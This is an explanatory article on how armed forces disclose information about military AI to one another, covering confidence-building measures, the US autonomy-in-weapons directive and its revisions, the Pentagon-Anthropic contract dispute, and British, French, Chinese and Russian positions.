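# Transparency and Information Exchange Between Armed Forces on Military AI

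## What armed forces disclose to each other, and why AI is harder to disclose

Armed forces share information about themselves with other states, including states they may one day fight. They publish strategies, give warning of large exercises, invite foreign officers to watch manoeuvres and keep telephone lines open to rival headquarters. They do this to avoid starting a war by mistake. Since about 2020, researchers and diplomats have tried to extend these practices to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces use to sort intelligence, plan supply, propose targets and steer weapons. This is harder because much of what a rival would like to know about a military AI system lies in its software, which visiting officers and satellites cannot inspect.

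### Confidence-building measures and what they are not

Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce misunderstanding about their forces without limiting the forces themselves. A transparency measure is a confidence-building measure that discloses information, either publicly or to chosen states. One familiar form is notification, which means telling other states in advance about an exercise, a test or a change of policy. Another is military-to-military contact, which is official communication between two armed forces through channels ranging from working groups to hotlines.

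The practice took shape after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies and had the two sides meet regularly to discuss them. In 1975 at Helsinki, 35 states formalised the practice by agreeing to exchange information about major military activities, announce them and let others observe them. The Vienna Document, Europe's later agreement on military transparency, builds on that agreement.

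The record since then is mixed. Collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies became fewer and less severe after 1972, but Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones in the 1980s, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). India and China had agreements restricting forces along their disputed border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there from 2020, using fists and clubs instead of firearms. More encouragingly, Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States through a Cold War channel after it invaded Ukraine, according to *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024). Such measures help prevent clashes only when states want to avoid them.

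Confidence-building differs from arms control, in which states agree to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons, though people often confuse the two. A government could publish every rule it has for armed drones and still build as many as it liked. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), writes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that such measures need not limit a country's development of AI and cannot replace treaties. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states have warned that confidence-building must not become a substitute for a binding treaty.

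Verification also differs from transparency, because it means checking independently that what a state has declared is true. Puscas (2024), in a fuller report also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the declarations that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention as scant and inconsistent, and notes that some contain errors because officials ran short of time or agencies failed to coordinate. Without verification, other states cannot tell such errors from deliberate false statements.

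Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The UN's repository of military confidence-building measures includes verification and restrictions on exercises, and UNIDIR (2023) also counts verification and military constraints among the historical tools. The narrower sense is useful because it separates three questions: whether a state has told others something, whether what it said was true, and whether it gave anything up.

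Transparency between armed forces can also be confused with public accountability at home, where a government answers to its own legislature, courts, press and voters for how it uses force. One document can serve both purposes. The US Department of Defense addressed the AI principles it adopted in 2020 to American technology companies and its own officials as well as to foreign governments. But a private briefing to a rival's general staff does not inform voters. Horowitz and Scharre see advantages in such privacy, because officials can tailor the message and feel less pressure to look tough. Similarly, a neighbouring state would not necessarily learn from a parliamentary inquiry into civilian deaths how the weapon will behave near its border.

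### What there is to disclose

Some of the information states might share is about their armed forces more than the AI systems themselves. Doctrine is the set of principles by which an armed force intends to organise and fight. Test and evaluation uses trials and analysis to check whether a system works as intended and where it fails. A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews.

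Military AI systems differ in how much of the decision is left to people. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action but does not fire weapons. People make the formal decision.

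Real weapons do not always fit these classes. CNAS's 2024 report classifies the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems as semi-autonomous. It says that Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and homes in on electronic emissions, probably already meets some governments' definition of an autonomous weapon. Many systems also have several modes, so a crew can change a system's class by switching modes.

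AI decision support makes disclosure harder because a government can truthfully say that a person approves every strike while software does most of the choosing. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A rival who is told that "a human decides" therefore learns something about the procedure but little about how much the human's judgement affects the decision.

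### Two identical drones

An inspector can count tanks, and a tank is still a tank the next morning. AI breaks both halves of that arrangement.

Two drones of the same model could patrol a disputed strait, one flown by a pilot ashore who must approve any shot, the other running software that lets it find, select and attack a ship by itself. They would look the same to the crew of a foreign frigate, with the same wings, sensors and missiles. Detecting a radio link would not show which was which, because an autonomous drone may also send pictures home. CNAS concluded in 2024 that autonomous weapons are likely to be essentially indistinguishable from remotely piloted ones, since autonomy is mostly a function of software. If the first drone's computer can run the second's software, the owner could also install it overnight, and anything the crew had learned about how the first drone was controlled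 would be out of date.

The captain has practical reasons to care whether a drone is autonomous. If a piloted drone turns towards the ship, a person decided to turn it and can be persuaded to turn back. If an autonomous drone does so, its government may have intended a threat, the drone may be following a rule nobody expected to apply there, or it may have a fault. Horowitz and Scharre add that commanders cannot recall their own autonomous system when the link to it is down.

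Suppose the owner truthfully declares that the second drone is autonomous. The captain still does not know how often it mistakes a trawler for a warship in haze. Machine-learning systems can do well in trials and then fail badly when conditions change. An observer cannot see the error rate, and the owner may not know it either. Nicolò Miotto, who works at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), points to deep uncertainty over whether anyone can test military AI well enough to confirm that it behaves as its designers intended (*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Even a state with no wish for secrecy may therefore be unable to disclose how reliable its systems are.

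The purpose of military software is also hard to infer from the software itself. Shoker and colleagues argue that possessing a base model does not predict how a state will use it, since the same model can summarise reports or pick out targets. Private companies lead much of the development, and Romansky (2025) argues in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* that this obscures how advanced any given state is and whether a system originally had a military purpose.

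Disclosure can also help an adversary. Miotto expects few governments to admit flaws in their most advanced systems to adversaries who might exploit them. Horowitz adds that information about how to make AI safe may help a rival build more reliable, and therefore more effective, weapons. But withholding information can worsen the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then arms in response. With AI, that response may include cutting tests short to field a system first.

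Armed forces can still observe how each other's AI systems behave. A foreign crew cannot inspect a drone's code but can see whether it keeps its distance, which is why Horowitz and Scharre favour agreed rules of conduct for autonomous craft. Miotto would likewise concentrate on hardware and deployments. He reasons that if a state sends a self-navigating reconnaissance drone to its border, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about whether its software works well. This argument is persuasive for an unarmed drone in peacetime but incomplete for the armed drone over the strait, where a software error is itself the danger.

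### The measures proposed for military AI

Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney made an early case for adapting the Cold War methods in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argued that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until it has been used in combat, and that dialogue may let them learn sooner and at less risk. They also warned that the old measures would probably fail if states copied them unchanged, because they grew out of particular conditions.

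Horowitz and Scharre followed in January 2021 with a long list of possible measures, which they offered as ideas to examine without endorsing them outright. The list includes statements of principle, a code of conduct, talks between militaries, and publishing how a state tests its AI, without the technical detail. Their most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules for operating autonomous craft, notice of deployments in disputed areas and possibly a hotline. Horowitz was still recommending a version of it in 2026.

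Another option is to mark drones with paint, lights or radio signals that show their degree of autonomy. An accurate marking would give the captain in the strait exactly the information needed, but a government could paint a false one just as easily. The marking is therefore not a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that is informative because a state with hostile plans would find it hard to imitate. By contrast, when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles under it, the missiles themselves prove the message.

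UNIDIR brought the subject to governments, publishing a survey of the risks in 2023. In 2024, Puscas suggested ten measures, including national AI strategies, outlines of how states conduct weapons reviews, shared lessons on testing, and regular exchanges between militaries on doctrine and rules of engagement. Shoker and colleagues proposed that states exchange the results of model evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These results describe what a model does without revealing how its makers built it, though Shoker and colleagues concede that they give only a partial view.

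These proposals differ in what a state discloses and to whom. A state can disclose information about policy, process, activity or capability. Policy is what a force says its rules are. Process is how it puts them into effect, through testing and legal review. Activity is what its units are doing or about to do. Capability is what a particular system can do and how reliably.

| What is disclosed | To the public | To allies | To rivals |
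|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Military AI strategies, statements of principle | Talks on common terms and principles | Talks on doctrine and rules of engagement |
| **Process** | Outlines of testing and weapons reviews | Common test standards, training for legal reviewers | The same outlines, without technical methods |
| **Activity** | Announcements of exercises and deployments | Notice and observation of exercises | Notice of deployments in disputed areas, incident hotlines |
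| **Capability** | Arms reports, markings on drones | Evaluation and red-team results | Demonstrations of new weapons, explanations of malfunctions |

The columns overlap because rivals read whatever a state publishes. Some popular proposals, such as keeping autonomous craft out of certain waters or keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, do not fit in the grid because they limit what forces may do. However, a state that announces such a limit also discloses a policy.

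Governments have given some indication of which measures they would accept. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, delegates from a range of countries scored the ten measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas treats the results as illustrative because the group was small.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
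| Publish lessons on testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military exchanges on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Publish an outline of how weapons reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates were most willing to accept a published strategy, which commits a government to little, but they expected somewhat more from direct talks between militaries. They found paying to train other countries' weapons reviewers (3.3 for acceptability) more acceptable than explaining their own reviews. None of the ten measures would require a state to reveal what a particular weapon can do or how often it fails, so even if states adopted all ten, the captain in the strait would still not know which drone had a pilot.

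## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has published its internal rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive is a standing order from the Pentagon's leadership to the armed services and the department's other branches. It sets out a policy and much of the process behind it, but does not identify specific weapons or give test results.

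American programme managers and commanders need the directive most, because they have to know whose approval to get, but officials also had other readers in mind. When the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who directed the office that receives requests for review, told reporters that the revision was meant to give "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

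### The rules in 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as deputy secretary of defense. Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), when she held the same post.

The 2023 directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the software is. Autonomous weapons include "operator-supervised" ones, which a person can stop but which do not wait for a person's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator has chosen the target or specific group of targets. That group can be a particular flotilla, but it cannot be defined as all ships of a certain model.

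Both versions require that weapons of either class let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither explains what level is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for legislators, quotes a 2018 US government paper as saying that no single level suits every weapon and situation. It adds that human judgement does not mean manual control. A commander who assesses an area, decides that a weapon is suitable and launches it may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

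The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. A panel of senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The main changes between versions of the directive concern who sits on the panel and which weapons are exempt from its review.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval before development** | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
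| **Approval before fielding** | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| **Exempt defensive weapons** | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases and craft against sudden or massed attack, but not selecting people as targets | The same, against equipment only; also supervised weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| **Other exemptions** | Semi-autonomous weapons; non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment, such as some jamming | The same |
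| **Waiver in urgent need** | Deputy secretary may waive the senior review, but not the legal review | Deputy secretary may waive the senior review; no stated exception |
| **Rules specific to AI** | None | Testing of AI components; compliance with the department's AI ethical principles |

Some smaller changes matter more to a foreign reader than the changes to which officials must sign off. The 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from starting to choose their own targets if they lost their radio link. The 2023 version omits this rule. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon and need senior review unless an exemption applied. But a foreign captain deciding whether to jam an American drone must now work this out from the definitions.

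The change to the waiver is also smaller than it appears. A separate paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver does not cover it. On a close reading, the deputy secretary can excuse the senior officials from checking that a legal review is complete, but cannot excuse the service from conducting one. The 2012 wording was unambiguous that the legal review could not be waived.

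The revisers also removed the word "human" in several places, so that "human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised". This has no practical effect, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. An analyst who compared the versions without the glossary could easily think the requirement for a human had been dropped.

### One drone through the review

Suppose the US Navy owns the piloted drone over the disputed strait. A pilot ashore must approve every shot, which makes the drone semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review. Navy lawyers must still examine it, and it must still be tested. Department procedures should also have officials record why the drone is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Outsiders who have read the directive know that this record should exist but cannot see it.

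The Navy now wants to install software that lets the drone find, select and attack warships by itself. This would turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, so the change needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The drone would be exempt if it only defended a crewed ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervised it, but it is not exempt because it attacks ships. If the Navy is unsure, it can ask a working group of policy officials, engineers, testers, lawyers and military staff.

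A foreign analyst could follow the directive's flow chart to the same conclusion only if they knew how the Navy intended to use the drone, because the exemptions depend on intended use. The same drone with the same software could avoid the review if an operator supervised it and the Navy assigned it only to protect an uncrewed vessel. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a real example, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive says an operator makes the final decision to attack. The drones are therefore used as semi-autonomous weapons, and their owner could make them autonomous by changing the procedure.

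Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the drone. They check that its design leaves room for human judgement and confines attacks to a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If the drone cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. They also check how its targeting logic accounts for risks to ships that are not targets, and whether the design limits failures, a testing plan exists, the plans for its AI fit the ethical principles, and lawyers have finished a preliminary review. Outsiders can learn from the directive what the officials check, but not what they find. The directive does not provide for any public notice that a review has started, succeeded or failed.

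Testers must then look for unexpected behaviour by the drone in realistic conditions and confirm that engineers can reprogram its software quickly. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not state them. The Department of Defense says that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, since the only way to reach the lowest possible risk would be never to attack. A rival can conclude that the Navy tolerates some chance of hitting the wrong ship, but cannot tell how large that chance is.

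A foreign crew might encounter the new version during this period. The directive defines fielding as operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The autonomous drone could therefore fly in an exercise near the strait before the second approval.

For that approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief on the panel. The officials now review results rather than plans, and outsiders also cannot see this review. The officials verify that training and controls let crews exercise judgement, that trials assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that the legal review is complete. They also verify that someone will monitor the drone for changes that could cause failures and that engineers can correct bad behaviour fast enough.

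The Navy must repeat the process if it changes the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that they "substantially differ" from what the panel approved. Smaller updates need further testing but no new signatures. Outsiders cannot tell whether an update was minor or should have gone back to the panel. In urgent cases, any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review, so even an outsider who knows that the drone is autonomous cannot be sure that the panel ever considered it.

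The captain in the strait can still learn from the directive that the drone, if it is autonomous and its owners followed their rules, should have limits on where and for how long it can attack. The captain would want to know what those limits are, but the Navy does not disclose them.

### What Congress is told

Almost nothing has been made public about actual reviews. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Pentagon officials had been "tight-lipped" since the 2023 update about which weapons had been reviewed and with what result. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security noted in July that the directive, read naturally, means the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and that no report contradicts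 this. But the department has not said so directly.

Congress has used the annual defence authorisation acts to obtain some of this information. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The next year's act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, with the first due on 31 December 2025. According to the summary in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the reports may be unclassified and may include a classified annex.

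The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver, under a provision now in the U.S. Code as *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*. The duty also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by reissuing the rules under a new number. According to the text in AGORA, each notice must describe the weapon, give the rationale and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though it too may have a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the subjects of the yearly report, which is useful given the looser waiver wording of 2023.

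These clauses make secret departures from the directive harder, because officials who waive a review must account for it to people outside the Pentagon. They help foreign governments much less. A rival knows that American legislators are entitled to ask, but not what they were told, because the reports go to the defence committees and are not necessarily published, even when unclassified. Nearly three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that officials had confirmed nothing in public.

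Auditors have disclosed more. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a report on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for target recognition. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the auditors found that, by officials' own account, the projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding does not prove that any weapon skipped a senior review, but it gives foreign readers a reason not to assume that Pentagon practice matches its written rules. The finding is also more credible than most disclosures because the auditors do not work for the department and the finding embarrasses it.

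### How outsiders have read it

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target, though this is the most common misreading of it. The Congressional Research Service tells legislators that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sounds like a promise that someone will decide on each shot. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats at the United Nations described the wording as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on circumstances.

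The flexibility makes sense because no single rule about human approval would suit both a ship's crew under missile attack, who may have seconds to respond, and officers planning a strike on a depot, who may have days. But a rival can learn little from such flexible wording. Two American officials could apply it honestly to the same drone and reach different conclusions, so a foreign officer has little hope of predicting what the Pentagon will decide.

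Campaigners read the 2012 text as stricter than it was. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, described it as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but criticised it as temporary, vaguely worded and open to being overridden by senior officials. Horowitz in effect rejected the moratorium description in 2023, when he told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He was right, since requiring signatures is not a ban. The campaigners' objections have held up better than that description, because officials can still waive the review and the central term still has no definition.

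Foreign governments also use the same words for different things. China's 2018 position paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started. Russia's papers for those talks describe a system that works without any involvement by an operator. An American weapon with a supervisor and an off switch is autonomous under the directive but fits neither description. If the Pentagon announced that it had fielded such a weapon, an officer in Beijing who applied the Chinese definition could imagine a much more alarming system. American officers could likewise take a Chinese assurance about "autonomous weapons" to cover far more than it does.

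Even readers who accept the Pentagon's definitions find gaps in them. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific target group. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the swarm can do much of what an autonomous weapon does while still being classified as semi-autonomous.

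A wider gap is that the directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon, so a decision-support system that proposes hundreds of targets for human approval needs no senior review under these rules. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Its case is strong, because a foreign government that wants to know how Americans choose targets will find detailed rules for drones in the directive but none for the software that sends them.

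The directive's 2023 text has several paragraphs on testing AI in weapons, but it does not cover specific testing protocols for AI outside them. Some accounts exaggerate this gap, including NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report that said the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a contract dispute revealed to foreign observers something about American intentions that the directive had left open. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the events. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using Claude, and officials worried that the company might try to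 restrict that use. They asked their AI suppliers to permit use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed to adapt its terms but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them.

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar the department's contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's motion for a stay.

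None of this shows that an autonomous weapon running on Claude existed, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons. But if the directive had already banned fully autonomous weapons, officials would have given up nothing on that point by accepting Anthropic's condition. They were instead prepared to lose a model that, by the company's account, was the department's most widely used frontier system. They may have cared less about autonomous weapons than about the principle that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Either way, they refused to rule out such weapons. Because neither side was addressing foreign armed forces, the episode is better evidence of the department's position than a prepared statement would be.

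### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum attributes the slow adoption of AI to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It calls for faster deployment, but also for continued testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. Applying the lesson of the Anthropic dispute, it directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend.

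The memorandum has mixed implications for transparency. The White House published it, so rivals knew in advance that the rules would change and roughly how. But it also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, and it did not require the Pentagon to publish the new directive. Officials are also to prepare standard methods for testing national security AI, but to publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum tells the intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI, including foreign "AI governance and policies" that pose a threat, which shows how seriously governments take such documents. Chinese and Russian agencies presumably study American policies just as carefully.

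The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a revision to the 2023 directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without releasing it. Congress should know which, because the secretary must report any change within 30 days.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the policy's existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft comes closer than the directive to explaining "appropriate" judgement. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, and that the weapon's records preserve the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

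If Congress enacted these provisions, the Pentagon could no longer drop the review by redrafting its own order, so foreign governments would have more reason to expect the review to continue. The draft would not hold back the weapons themselves, though, and the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work, but the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

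### Autonomous Warfare Command

Secretary Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that the United States would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to bring drones and robots quickly into all the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he presented it as a response to drone warfare in Ukraine and to advances in AI-enabled targeting. Soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs would adapt weapons together in short cycles.

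An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress does not provide it.

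The announcement gives rivals a good idea of the scale and speed that the Pentagon wants, but much less information about autonomy, despite the command's name. The command will bring together the services' scattered drone programmes, and a drone may have a human pilot on every flight. A foreign planner who assumed that every weapon under an "autonomous warfare" command chose its own targets would overestimate what the Americans had fielded.

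The plan for short cycles is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 directive. If engineers change a drone's targeting software every few weeks, someone must keep deciding whether the latest version differs substantially from the one the senior panel approved. Sending each version back to the panel would defeat the purpose of the new command, but treating every change as minor would leave the panel's approval covering software it never considered. The revised directive is the obvious place to settle this, so it is more frustrating that it is not public.

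### What a changeable policy tells a rival

A directive is weaker than a treaty or a statute. Each version of this one carries a single official's signature, and a successor can replace it without asking Congress or a foreign government. A sceptical Chinese planner might therefore dismiss it as public relations.

Other armed forces have some reason to trust the directive's public text, because it is also the working order for the Pentagon's own staff. If the US government published false rules, it would mislead its own programme managers as well as its enemies. It could issue secret instructions that contradicted the public ones, but it would have to run two systems and hide the difference from thousands of people. The record before 2026 also suggested continuity. The requirement for appropriate human judgement survived from 2012 to 2023 through three presidencies, with only administrative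 changes in 2017 and a revision that Horowitz called "not a major policy change".

The directive is reasonable evidence of how the Pentagon was organising its decisions when it published the text, but much weaker evidence of what American weapons will do in a war some years away. By then a new secretary may have rewritten the rules, or a deputy secretary may have waived them. The 2026 memorandum made revision yearly, which shortened the period for which anyone can rely on the text. The classified annex also means that the public rules may no longer be the whole policy.

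Yearly revision could still help a rival if the Pentagon published every version. Readers learned from the 2023 text that exemptions now covered the defence of uncrewed vessels, and they could ask why. Comparing versions each year would show whether the review was getting stricter or looser. If the Pentagon replaced the text in private, a foreign military staff could keep planning around rules that no longer applied. Prompt publication would prevent that and reveal little secret information, since the directive has never named a weapon.

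## What other military powers have published

Of the other large military powers, Britain comes closest to the American practice of publishing the rules its own staff must follow. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out British policy on military AI. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, turns that policy into instructions.

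France and China have mostly written for other governments. France joined six other European states in a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and China submitted its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the same talks. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI in its armed forces in 2022, and Russian diplomats have set out their definitions in papers for the UN. Israel has published very little.

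A foreign military planner would want answers to the same five questions from each of these governments.

| | Binds the armed forces? | Defines autonomy? | Names who approves a weapon? | Describes testing? | Admits exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, 2022 and 2024** | Yes, where the text uses "must" | Yes, by what the system can do | Yes, by level of risk | Yes, without pass marks | Yes, after a risk assessment |
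| **France, joint UN paper, 2022** | No, it proposes international rules | Only the extreme case, outside all human control | No | No, only "risk mitigation" | No |
| **China, UN paper, 2022** | No, it proposes international rules | Yes, as no human control during the entire task | No | No | Each state chooses its own measures |
| **Russia, UN papers** | No, they state a position | Yes, as no involvement by an operator | No | Only in general terms | No |
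| **Israel, statements on Gaza** | No, they describe practice | No | People are involved, but not which people | No | No |

A "no" in the last column is not a sign of strictness. A government that has published no rule has no exceptions to admit.

### Orders and diplomatic positions

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones, so foreign readers can tell which are which. Project teams must keep separate datasets for training, testing and verifying a model. Where possible, they should collect the verification data separately, because data from a single source may not show how the model performs when conditions change.

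The cover note weakens these orders. In it, the Ministry of Defence calls the publication, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. A rival who read JSP 936 in November 2024 therefore learned what Britain intended to require, which not every project was doing yet.

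The Ministry of Defence has since published some evidence of progress. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) list the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the first to put the order into practice. By 2025 each major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. A rival would care more about whether these officers have ever stopped a weapon, which is harder than appointing them.

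The French and Chinese papers are proposals to other governments and contain no instructions for French or Chinese officers. The European group would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate other autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks. France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, made much the same distinction in 2021, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting partly autonomous ones under conditions. A planner can conclude that France sees no need for lethal weapons outside all human control, but few armed forces would want them. The joint paper leaves open the harder question of who in Paris would approve a drone that picks its own targets within a commander's limits.

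### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Britain and the United States define "autonomous" differently. The American definition depends on whether an operator must choose the target. Britain's JSP 936 defines an autonomous system by its capabilities: it takes a high-level goal from a person, perceives its surroundings and can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight, even if someone is overseeing it.

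The Royal Navy could class a drone as an autonomous system if its software planned its own patrol, even if a pilot approved every shot. The US Navy would call the same aircraft a semi-autonomous weapon. If the captain of a foreign frigate asked whether such a drone was autonomous, these two close allies could honestly give opposite answers.

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (May 2026) reports that the government told the UN in 2024 that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. But the submission defines such weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The assurance is therefore close to circular, because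 any weapon that ministers consider compliant with the policy is by definition not fully autonomous, however little its operator does.

Al Carns, as armed forces minister, told the newspaper that some British missile systems already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". He saw no conflict between these systems and the policy, whose wording does not necessarily rule them out.

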